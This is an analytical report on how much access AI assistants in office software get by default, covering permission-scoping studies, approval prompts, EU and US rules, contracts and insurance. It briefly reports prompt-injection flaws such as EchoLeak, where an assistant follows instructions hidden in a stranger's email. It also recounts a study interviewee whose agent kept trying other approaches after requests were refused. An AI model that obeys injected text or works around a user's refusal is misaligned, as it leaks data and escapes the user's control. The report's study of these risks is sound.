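The best recent figures on the drawbacks of tighter permissions come from Noyan (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, which tested software that read a description of each task at an invented company and predicted which permissions the task needed. On 100 test tasks, a small specialised model withheld at least one necessary permission 21% of the time and granted at least one unnecessary permission 23% of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 11% and 42%.

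Noyan had decided in advance that organisations could realistically enforce such a system only if it withheld a needed permission on fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met that standard. The system can ask the user for a missing permission, so the task need not fail, but these requests would interrupt roughly one task in five with one model and one in nine with the other.

Goel ran actual tasks, though very few of them. Giving an agent fewer tools cut unsafe runs from four in ten to none. Successful runs fell from seven in ten to six, but a difference of one run could easily be chance. In another scenario, Goel removed credentials that the agent had inherited from its environment. Unsafe runs fell from ten in ten to none, and every run still completed its task. Some access can therefore be removed with little loss because the work never needed it.

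The effects of stricter permissions on performance and expense also depend on the model, according to *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies. Training may also help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid access it didn't need, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. They still recommend permission checks outside the model.

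None of these tests used an assistant built into an office suite. Microsoft or Google could run such a test by giving some customers a narrower default and counting how often those customers' employees ask for more access. Until a vendor does, there is little evidence that narrow permissions would ruin the product or that they would have no drawbacks.

### Do people read approval prompts?

A common objection to requiring approval is that constant prompts train people to click yes, and there is some evidence for this among people who use coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. But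 reports of problems can't show how often prompts prevented them.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust. Refusing doesn't always work either. One interviewee turned down several requests and watched the agent try another approach, but didn't know whether it was still staying within the limit.

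The most direct test had more complicated results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
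|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model, which passed some actions to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of unrequested actions, which is the opposite of what you would expect from fatigue. But they spent less than two and a half minutes on the decisions, so the study can't show what happens after six months of prompts. Yan also assigned some people to the third group without randomising.

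The result still counts against approval as a main defence, because people who were presumably not yet tired of prompts allowed two in five of these actions. Some approvals were understandable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. More worryingly, 12 of the 34 people who saw every prompt let it read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Writing rules in advance didn't solve the problem, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then mostly said yes.

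Prompts are therefore better reserved for a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages outside the firm. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each prompt show whether the user could undo the action. For reading files, a permission check is more reliable than asking a tired accountant to approve each request.

### Recall and the Windows agents

Microsoft has narrowed a default under pressure. In May 2024 it announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the screen so that people can search what they did earlier. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new class of PCs. Security researchers objected that it would create a detailed record of everything a person had looked at, and in June 2024 Microsoft announced that users would have to opt in.

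Microsoft was cautious from the start with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* announced that the agent would be off by default. A news article, *Microsoft tries to head off the “novel security risks” of Windows 11*, took this as a sign that the company had learned from Recall's "botched rollout". The journalist's inference is plausible.

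Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the Windows defaults as of December 2025. Only an administrator can turn on the agent features, but doing so turns them on for everyone who uses the computer. Each agent then has its own account and a separate workspace. In newer preview versions of Windows, an agent needs the user's permission to open files in six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. The user can choose to always allow access, be asked each time, or never allow it. Microsoft also released preview controls that let a company's IT department manage these settings centrally.

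These defaults restrict when an agent may start, but give it fairly broad access once it does. A single file permission covers all six folders and lets the agent change files as well as read them. To get a summary of one invoice in his Downloads folder, Tom has to give the agent far more access than the task needs. The agent can also open any folder that is available to everyone who signs in to the computer.

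Recall and the Windows agents show that Microsoft can ship a product that requires the user's permission, and the existence of a workable alternative can matter in a product liability case. But the agent features were still experimental in December 2025, so Microsoft gave up little by leaving them off by default. It gave up more by doing the same with Recall, which it had been promoting as a main reason to buy the new PCs.

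## What do security rules say about default settings?

Microsoft changed Recall's default after public criticism, not because a security law required the change. From 11 December 2027, EU law will set requirements for how vendors configure many software products before selling them. The Cyber Resilience Act, or *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It places most duties on the "manufacturer", which for an embedded AI feature is usually the vendor.

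### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Point 2(b) of the security requirements in Annex I of the Act requires vendors to supply products "with a secure by default configuration" that the user can restore later. The Act doesn't define the phrase. Like the rest of point 2, this requirement applies "where applicable" and on the basis of the vendor's own risk assessment, so the vendor is the first to judge what is secure.

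Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026, explains that a vendor must not measure risk against its own tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available safeguards can't adequately address a risk, the vendor may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

A vendor and a business customer can agree on a less secure configuration, but only for a tailor-made product. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give the example of software built for one customer's closed network. A customer-relationship platform sold to many businesses doesn't qualify, even if the vendor makes minor changes for each. A standard office suite presumably doesn't either, so a clause in the vendor's ordinary terms could not waive the requirement.

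Annex I also requires products to protect against unauthorised access, limit the openings available to attackers, and process only data that are "limited to what is necessary in relation to the intended purpose". This last rule covers all data, unlike the EU's separate duty of data protection by default, which covers only personal data.

Most of these assistants arrive through updates, so the rules on updates matter too. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Vendors must also deliver them separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. Customers should therefore be able to get the latest fixes without accepting a new assistant in the same package, although the vendor may still install the assistant automatically in a separate one.

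Under Article 64, a vendor that breaches these requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €600 million, so a vendor with a turnover of €200 billion could face a fine of up to €5 billion.

### What is already in force

As of 5 December 2026, vendors have to report certain security problems, but the requirements in Annex I of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act don't apply yet. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed but still lists the version of 20 November 2024 as current. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, confirms that the guidance changed no dates and that reporting began on 11 September 2026.

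A vendor that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix. Vendors must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the reporting duties also cover products that were on the market before December 2027.

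The duty to report vulnerabilities applies only to those that attackers have actually exploited, so it would have produced few reports about the flaws that researchers found in Copilot and its competitors. If Microsoft, like Cato, knew of no real attacks using ReLeak, it would have had nothing to report under this duty.

A vendor is unlikely to report an unsafe default as a vulnerability if it regards the behaviour as intended, as ServiceNow did with agent discovery. The Act defines vulnerabilities more broadly, to include any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, so a feature can work as designed and still meet the definition.

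### Which products the Act covers

The answer depends largely on where the software runs, which has odd results for office suites. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary of the final guidance, the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own systems. It doesn't cover software that users only access remotely, unless that software supports a covered product.

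A desktop word processor is therefore in scope. Its cloud assistant is too, if it counts as "remote data processing". To count, the processing must happen at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have developed the software or taken responsibility for its development. The processing behind a button that summarises a document would probably qualify, because the function that depends on it doesn't have to be the product's main one.

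Claude is a harder case because Anthropic develops the model and Microsoft supplies the word processor. The Act's recitals exclude cloud services that other companies design outside the manufacturer's responsibility. Whether this exclusion applies to a subprocessor's model is arguable. But the Act would still cover Microsoft's own software, which selects the files to retrieve and send to Claude, so most questions about inherited access would fall under the Act even if the model did not.

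A suite that people use only in a browser is generally outside the Act. If the vendor also offers a phone app or a browser extension, that counts as a product under the guidance, and the Act also covers the cloud service behind it to the extent that the app or extension needs it. The Act could therefore apply when an accountant asks an assistant about a mailbox through an installed app, but not when a colleague asks the same assistant about the same mailbox in a browser. Similarly, ServiceNow's software looks like a product when a customer runs its own copy and like a service when ServiceNow hosts it.

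### When an assistant arrives by update

The hardest case is an assistant that a vendor adds to an older product. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet the main requirements only if they undergo a "substantial modification" from that date. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with Annex I or changes the purpose for which the vendor originally assessed the product. Microsoft's automatic installation of the Copilot app in the summer of 2026 does not count because it happened before the December 2027 date.

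The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a March draft that the July guidance replaced, gave the example of a consumer app that organises emails and documents. The vendor then adds an update that profiles users and decides by itself which content to promote or suppress. The Commission considered this update a substantial modification. An assistant that sorts the inbox unasked resembles the example, but one that summarises a message on request is a weaker case.

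Another example of a substantial modification was a dashboard that had only displayed data from machines and then gained the ability to control them. Copilot similarly went from answering questions to editing spreadsheets. The draft also told vendors to consider whether an update opens new routes for threats or makes new attacks possible. An assistant that reads emails from strangers does both, as EchoLeak showed.

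Vendors can avoid this result by assessing later features in advance. The draft describes a monitoring product that includes automated controls but has them switched off. Switching them on later is not a substantial modification, because the vendor's original assessment covered their risks and safeguards. A vendor could likewise include a future assistant in its original assessment, but it would have to explain how it meant to control the risks.

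The draft and final guidance seem to differ on what a substantial modification requires. The draft required the manufacturer to make the modified product comply with the Act "in its entirety" before supplying it. Orrick reports that the final guidance does not require vendors to bring an entire pre-2027 product into compliance. An assistant added in 2028 might therefore have to meet Annex I, while the suite's old sharing settings, which helped create the oversharing, might not.

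### When NIS2 applies instead

For a web-only suite, the more relevant law is the NIS2 Directive, which requires organisations in important sectors to manage their cybersecurity risks. It covers providers of cloud services, including online software, if they are at least medium-sized. EU countries had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024, so it doesn't depend on the dates in the Cyber Resilience Act.

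NIS2 regulates how an organisation runs its systems, not how a product is configured when a customer receives it. Its implementing rules for cloud providers require least privilege only for access to the provider's own systems. They would help stop a Microsoft engineer from browsing a customer's files without good reason, but they don't specify how many of those files Copilot should search on an employee's behalf.

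NIS2 can also put the burden on the customer. A hospital or energy company covered by the directive needs its own access-control policy and has to consider the security of its suppliers. If a vendor switches on an assistant with broad access, the hospital is legally required to deal with the resulting risk. Tom's accountancy firm is probably outside the directive, since accountancy isn't one of the listed sectors.

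### Does "secure by default" forbid broad access?

There are two plausible readings of point 2(b). On a narrow reading, a vendor must not ship settings with recognised security weaknesses, such as a shared password or an outdated form of encryption. On a broad reading, it must also start each feature with the least access that the product's purpose allows. The difference matters for several of the defaults already described, assuming that the Act covered each product:

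| Default setting | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer's connection uses the same secret credential | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| An example agent can create records in any table | Probably allowed if the sign-in checks work | Not allowed |
| Agents can recruit one another | Probably allowed | Off until the customer chooses it |
| An assistant can read everything its user can open | Allowed | Allowed only if its purpose requires this |

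The narrow reading has some support in the text. The Act requires protection from *unauthorised* access, and an assistant with delegated access opens only files that its user is allowed to open. The Commission's FAQs also say that vendors should judge the default in light of the product's intended purpose. If a vendor describes that purpose as answering questions about all of a person's work, access to all that work looks necessary.

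But point 2(a) already bans known exploitable vulnerabilities, so point 2(b) would add little if it only repeated that ban. The FAQs give the example of a microcontroller, a small computer on a chip, whose manufacturer may have to ship it with its network interfaces disabled. The manufacturer disables them, even though a working interface isn't a flaw, because an unused connection creates needless risk. An assistant's unused connection to the mailbox could create the same kind of risk.

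The EU's cybersecurity agency leans towards the broad reading in its practical advice. In its *Secure by Design and Default Playbook*, ENISA (2026) tells smaller manufacturers to keep any feature that isn't essential to a product's core function switched off until the user opts in. It also recommends starting with "the most restrictive permissions possible" and reviewing the defaults whenever a new feature is added. An assistant added to an email program that already works would be hard to describe as essential to the program's core function.

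The playbook is less clear as a guide to the law. An annex matches each of the playbook's principles to the Act's requirements. It links restrictive initial permissions to point 2(b), but links the general principle of least privilege to other points, on unauthorised access, data integrity and data minimisation. ENISA says that the matching is indicative and that the playbook isn't legal guidance.

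The most defensible position is between the two readings. Nothing in the Act or the official guidance bans broad inherited access outright, but a vendor can't justify it merely by pointing out that the user already had permission. The vendor's risk assessment should cover prompt injection, which researchers had demonstrated publicly by 2023. If the vendor can't reliably stop an assistant from following instructions in a stranger's email, it has to reduce the risk another way, such as by limiting what the assistant reads or where it can send data.

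Cautious and ambitious vendors can interpret the Cyber Resilience Act's wording differently and ship quite different products, though some of it may become clearer before December 2027. If a product complies with an officially recognised "harmonised standard", its vendor can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, but cyberresilienceact.eu reported that the EU had recognised no such standards for the Act as of 27 July 2026. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

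### Voluntary codes

Outside the EU, the main guidance on defaults for business software is voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA launched its Secure by Design programme in April 2023. As part of it, CISA proposed replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing a safe product's settings. Microsoft's remedies for oversharing amount to a hardening guide, since the customer has to switch nearly all of them on.

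In May 2024, CISA invited software companies to sign a pledge with seven goals, and Microsoft and Google were among the first to sign. Signatories promised to try to show measurable progress within a year in areas such as default passwords and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. None of the goals concerns how much of a customer's data a new feature may read. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had led the programme, left CISA in April 2025. ENISA lists both as contributors to its playbook, so European guidance now includes some of the programme's expertise.

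Under Britain's Software Security Code of Practice, from May 2025, vendors should follow secure-by-default principles throughout development. Under the government's earlier Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, from January 2025, developers and operators should grant an AI system that interacts with other systems only the permissions its function requires, and should assess the risks. ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on the AI code.

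The AI code comes closest of these texts to a rule about inherited access. It addresses the customer as well as the vendor, because the organisation that runs an AI system may count as its operator. But a vendor can define "what its function requires" broadly, just as it can with "intended purpose" in the EU Act.

Vendors also face no fines under these codes for not following them. The codes may still influence what customers ask for, since the EU Act's recitals confirm that buyers can demand stricter security than the law requires.

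### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act adds little to the rules on default access for an ordinary workplace assistant. Its main duties depend on what people use an AI system for, not on how many files it can open. The vendor must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A panel labelled "Copilot" in a word processor probably meets that standard, but users can't learn from the label that the assistant can search their mailboxes.

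However, the Act requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity and human oversight if the assistant's intended use is one it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or evaluating employees. These duties don't apply yet. The classification depends on intended use rather than how much data the assistant can read, so access to 20,000 confidential files would not by itself make an assistant high-risk.

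The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against theft and attack. This duty covers the model itself, such as Claude or GPT, not a customer's tenant. According to Orrick, the Commission may publish guidance on how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act apply together, which would help vendors whose assistants fall under both.

### Do secure defaults reduce harm?

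The best evidence comes from sign-in settings. In October 2019, Microsoft began giving new tenants a package called "security defaults", which requires multi-factor authentication and blocks older sign-in methods that can't support it. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022), Weinert, then a Microsoft executive, reported that tenants with the package had 80% less compromise than tenants overall.

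This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the default. New tenants may differ from old ones in size, age of software and appeal to attackers. Organisations that turned the package off may have done so because they depended on old equipment that was already vulnerable. The package also made several changes at once, so the comparison can't show how much each one helped.

The comparison group also biases the result, but in the opposite direction. The overall population includes the protected organisations, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose half of all tenants had the package and were compromised at 0.2 times the average rate. The other half must then have been compromised at 1.8 times the average rate, so the protected group's rate would be 89% lower than theirs, compared with 80% lower than the average. The one-half share is hypothetical, but the bias exists whatever the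 true share.

A later Microsoft study, *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., 2023), estimated that multifactor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22%. That figure covers accounts that used the protection, whoever turned it on, so it provides little evidence about the effect of turning it on by default. Google has more direct evidence from automatically enrolling more than 150 million people in two-step verification. It reported in February 2022 that compromises among those accounts had fallen by half. Google followed the same people over time, which avoids some of the problems in Microsoft's comparison, but it published no control group, so it is unclear how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

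Together, these figures make it likely that a secure default prevents harm when the protection works and most people wouldn't have turned it on. They are weaker evidence for limiting what an assistant can read. A second sign-in step keeps strangers out and takes the user a few seconds, whereas a narrower search may hide a file the user needs. Stronger sign-in also wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker exploited the access of an employee who had signed in properly.

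## What can buyers control through procurement, contracts and insurance?

A customer that wants narrower access than the law requires can ask for it in the contract. However, most organisations review software when they buy it, using a security questionnaire and a legal check of the terms before a manager signs the order. An embedded AI feature can arrive later through an update that needs no new order, so nothing prompts anyone to repeat the review.

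Suppose Tom's accountancy firm signed a three-year contract for its office suite in 2024. Its reviewer asked where the vendor stored files and who could open them, and got good answers. By 2026 the suite includes an assistant that searches Tom's mailbox and may send text to another company's model. The firm's next scheduled review is at renewal in 2027. By then staff will rely on the assistant, so the firm will find it harder to refuse it.

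### Rules for US federal buyers

US agencies have detailed rules for buying AI, but these leave out many embedded features. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025; Office of Management and Budget memo M-25-22) requires contracts to let the agency test an AI system regularly. Contracts must also ban the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data without its explicit consent.

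The memo does not apply to a "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". OMB took this wording from a statute that Congress passed in December 2022, three months before Microsoft launched Copilot. An agency decides whether a product qualifies by considering whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes besides AI. Based on OMB's examples, a word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, while one that people use mainly for its AI would not.

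The chat assistant inside an ordinary copy of Word looks exempt under that test, but a separate Copilot licence looks like a purchase of AI. Neither question concerns how much the feature can read. A spelling checker reads the open document and an assistant with inherited access can search thousands of files, but both may be exempt if they come with the word processor.

Under M-25-22, agencies "should consider, where relevant" requiring vendors to notify them before adding AI features to a system under contract. This is only a recommendation, and it doesn't cover exempt products. The memo also applies only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and to renewals from that date, so a software update doesn't bring an existing contract under it. An agency can still put a notice clause in its office-suite contract on its own initiative.

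Federal buyers have also lost a check that an update could trigger. From 2022, OMB required agencies to obtain a form from software producers stating that they followed secure development practices, including for existing products after a major version change. In January 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew that policy as "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to decide whether to keep using the form. This only modestly reduces buyers' control over default access, because the form concerned how a company builds its software. A vendor could have signed it truthfully and still shipped an assistant that reads everything its user can open.

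### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, has gone further than OMB. Its clause on large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a policy it can apply before completing formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to.

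GSA changed its treatment of embedded AI features after the June draft. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), that draft exempted models inside common commercial products and AI functions "incidental" to the main purchase, but did not define "incidental". BSA, a trade body for software companies, asked GSA to expand the exception for commercial products. The final clause instead lists document and productivity tools among the products it covers. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), these tools are covered only if the AI is a material feature and handles government data.

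The clause automatically drops out of a contract if the government neither needs nor uses the product's AI functions and doesn't let them process its data. This is sensible for an agency that buys a word processor and leaves the AI assistant off. It is less clear what happens if the vendor switches the assistant on a year later. The agency would have a good argument that the clause now applies, but it would be better off if the contract settled the question in advance.

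Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms, including "click-wrap" terms that a user accepts by pressing a button. This matters for embedded features because a vendor can add a feature with new terms, and the employee who accepts them has no authority to renegotiate a government contract. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), another trade group, had asked GSA not to override contractors' standard agreements.

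The final notice requirement is weaker than the one GSA proposed in June, which would have required contractors to give at least 30 days' notice before a planned material change. The final clause gives them seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the system less accurate or capable. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it after it has happened.

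A vendor may not have to give notice when it widens a default. When Microsoft extended Copilot Chat to users' entire inboxes, the assistant presumably became more useful. An agency could argue that letting an assistant read more weakens its "behavioral constraints", but the vendor could reply that the model behaves as before and only has access to more data. GSA wrote its list with the model's behaviour in mind, so the list doesn't cover changes in access well.

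Some other rights are stronger. The government can suspend use of the model at any time and can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. When compliance depends on how the customer configures the system, contractors must also provide guidance and the technical means to comply. That should give an agency the settings it needs, but its administrators still have to use them.

### Switching features off first

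European institutions have sometimes acted before settling the contractual questions. In February 2026, Politico reported that the European Parliament's IT department had disabled built-in AI features, including writing and summarising tools, on the work devices of members and staff. Some features sent data to cloud services for tasks that could have run on the device, and the department was still trying to establish how much data the suppliers received. It did not disable ordinary email, calendar and document apps.

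Turning off an AI feature on its own devices is a good approach for a buyer that can't wait for a negotiation, because it needs no agreement from the vendor. The buyer needs central control of the devices and a switch that works. This approach is less effective for a feature that runs in the vendor's cloud, because turning off a button on a tablet may leave the same assistant available in a browser.

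### What the standard terms promise

A customer that leaves the feature on depends on its contract if something goes wrong. The table summarises the published standard terms for Microsoft, Google Workspace and Salesforce as of 2025. Large customers often negotiate different terms.

| | Microsoft | Google Workspace | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the service | May make commercially reasonable changes | May make commercially reasonable changes, and tells customers who subscribe to notices about material ones | Promises not to reduce overall functionality or security materially |
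| Main warranty | Service meets its uptime commitments | Service meets its uptime commitments | Service works materially as its documentation describes |
| Usual limit on liability | Fees for the product in the 12 months before the incident | Fees under the agreement in the previous 12 months | Fees for the services concerned in the previous 12 months |
| Indemnity | Intellectual-property claims, including many about Copilot's output | Intellectual-property claims, including many about generated output | Intellectual-property claims about the service |
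| Customer's security duties | Secure whatever the customer controls | Use the available controls and protect accounts | Make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access |

The warranties don't cover most cases of inherited access, because the service is running and working as documented, as it was when Copilot showed Tom his colleagues' salaries. Salesforce's promise about overall security is more useful. A customer might argue that adding an agent that follows instructions in text from strangers makes the product materially less secure, though Salesforce could answer that new safeguards elsewhere made up for it.

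Indemnities, which are vendors' promises to cover claims against the customer, also miss the main risk. Microsoft will defend Tom's firm if a publisher sues because Copilot's output copied a book, provided that the firm used the required safeguards, but that promise doesn't cover a client's lawsuit over Copilot revealing her tax return. Vendors can estimate the cost of copyright claims across all their customers and have an interest in reassuring them. The cost of a leak depends on what each customer keeps in its files, which the vendor doesn't know.

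Microsoft's terms also remove the limit on liability for breaches of confidentiality, except those involving "Customer Data", meaning the emails and documents that the customer stores in the service. Liability could therefore be unlimited if someone stole a price list that the customer had sent to Microsoft's sales team, but it would still be limited if someone stole all of the customer's client files from the service.

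In its data-protection addendum, Microsoft promises that customers can decline a new feature that comes with materially worse data-protection terms, without losing existing functions. This is a valuable precedent for contract negotiations. However, the promise applies only when the terms are worse, and a feature can read far more of a customer's data under unchanged terms.

### Whose terms cover an outside model?

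A buyer's contractual protection can change while the product looks the same. For example, customers first used Claude in Microsoft 365 under Anthropic's own terms. Anthropic is now Microsoft's subprocessor, so customers can take a complaint to Microsoft under their existing contract.

Under the first arrangement, a customer affected by a leak could have had to deal with two contracts and prove which company was at fault. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 also limited liability for most claims to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that used Claude through a Microsoft licence had probably paid Anthropic nothing directly, so under a literal reading of the terms it could have recovered nothing from Anthropic for most claims.

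The subprocessor arrangement fixes that problem, but it doesn't raise Microsoft's limit. A customer that turns on an advanced model such as Claude Fable 5 also partly returns to the earlier position, because Microsoft's agreement doesn't cover the data Anthropic stores. An administrator who picks a model from a menu may therefore be changing which contract terms apply, and a good menu would show this.

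A vendor can also promise only what it controls. GSA's clause normally requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer a replacement model for testing before the old one is retired, for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. According to Zava, this requirement is much weaker when another company decides to retire the model. The contractor then has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor once it is available. Zava suggests asking to see the original notice, which would show whether the vendor delayed passing it on.

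### A leak that costs €3 million

Suppose Tom's firm pays its vendor €200,000 a year, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to 12 months' fees. An outsider uses a flaw in the assistant to steal client files. The theft costs the firm €3 million: €700,000 for investigators, lawyers and notifying clients, €1.1 million in payments to those clients, and €1.2 million in lost profit when some of them leave.

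If the vendor has broken the contract, it pays the losses that the contract allows the firm to recover, up to the limit. Standard terms usually exclude lost profits, so this example assumes that only the first €1.8 million counts. The firm could recover less in practice, because parties often dispute whether payments to clients are recoverable.

| Terms | Vendor pays | Firm bears, before insurance |
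|---|---|---|
| Vendor has broken no term | €0 | €3,000,000 |
| Limit of 12 months' fees | €200,000 | €2,800,000 |
| Data-breach limit of five times annual fees | €1,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Data-breach limit of ten times annual fees | €1,800,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Ten times annual fees, with lost profits included | €2,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

Under the ordinary limit, the vendor pays under 7% of the loss. Raising the limit to five times the fees, a compromise that lawyers call a "super-cap", moves another €800,000 of the loss to the vendor. Raising it above nine times the fees gains the firm nothing more unless it also negotiates a change to the exclusion of lost profits, which buyers can easily overlook if they focus on the multiple.

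The definition of "fees" can matter as much. Under Microsoft's standard terms, the limit depends on what the customer paid for the product at fault. If Copilot accounts for €30,000 of the firm's €200,000, Microsoft could argue that the limit is €30,000. For free products, the limit is $5,000. That lower limit may arguably apply to an assistant included in a paid suite at no extra cost, so a customer should get an answer in writing before letting the assistant read clients' files.

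Liability limits in a contract between a buyer and a vendor bind only those two companies. They do not determine what an injured person can claim from the vendor, and product liability law restricts the vendor's ability to exclude some of those claims.

If such a leak has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, a higher limit that moves €800,000 of the loss to the vendor is worth €8,000 a year to the firm, or 4% of its fees. But the vendor cannot treat the risk like car insurance, where accidents happen mostly one at a time, because a flaw like EchoLeak exists at every customer simultaneously. If attackers exploited it at 1,000 firms like Tom's, the vendor would owe €1 billion under the higher limit instead of €200 million. That is a fair reason for a vendor to resist unlimited liability, and also to be careful about which features it switches on for all customers at once.

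### Delta and the update it hadn't wanted

A lawsuit over a faulty update may show how far courts will enforce these limits. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited its liability to an amount "in the single-digit millions". If they are right, Delta could recover less than 2% of the losses it claims.

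Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Delta says that it had turned off automatic updates, and that CrowdStrike sent the disputed update anyway through a channel Delta had not authorised. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but not the smaller content updates that specified which threats the program should look for. Administrators of AI features face a similar difficulty when one setting blocks an app and another controls the same assistant elsewhere.

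In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, along with a narrower version of its fraud claim. These claims matter because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract shield a company from liability for its own gross negligence. The ruling let Delta try to prove its case but did not decide that the contract's liability limit fails. The case had not reached trial by early 2026.

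Delta's gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike would be hard to copy in a dispute about AI defaults. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. An AI assistant that reads too much has usually passed its tests, because the vendor built it to read. Microsoft's failure to respect "Confidential" labels in two mail folders is closer to Delta's case, but carelessness is far from gross negligence.

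The trespass claim is more relevant because it raises the question of whether a customer's general agreement to receive updates covers an update the customer had tried to refuse. A firm that explicitly turned an assistant off and later found it running would have a much better argument than a firm that never touched the setting. This is another reason to record a refusal even when the feature is already off.

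### What insurance still covers

Insurance can pay for some losses that the vendor doesn't, but insurers have been narrowing their cover for AI. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies from January 2026. One version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some privacy claims. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

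W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time.

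The broad wording could leave a firm uninsured for AI it never decided to use. Suppose Tom relies on a summary that appeared automatically at the top of an email, misses a deadline in the full text, and costs a client €90,000. The firm would normally claim on its professional liability policy. With a Berkley-style exclusion, the insurer could argue that the claim arose from the use of AI, even though the vendor had turned the summaries on and Tom may not have known that AI wrote them. A firm whose policy has such an exclusion should ask its broker whether it applies to features built into ordinary software, and try to have them exempted.

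The general liability exclusions may make little difference for a leak, because insurers have been excluding data breaches from many of those policies since 2014. Cyber insurance is more likely to pay, and it commonly covers the costs of investigators, notification, legal defence and claims from people whose data leaked. Some insurers have confirmed that this cover extends to AI. Coalition, for example, announced in 2024 that it would treat a security failure involving AI like any other under its policies.

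Whether an insurer pays depends largely on what triggers the cover. If an outsider steals files through an injected instruction, the incident resembles an ordinary breach. The salary file is harder to classify, because Tom had permission to open it and the assistant acted within his permissions. A policy that requires "unauthorised access" may not cover it, but one that also includes accidental disclosure might.

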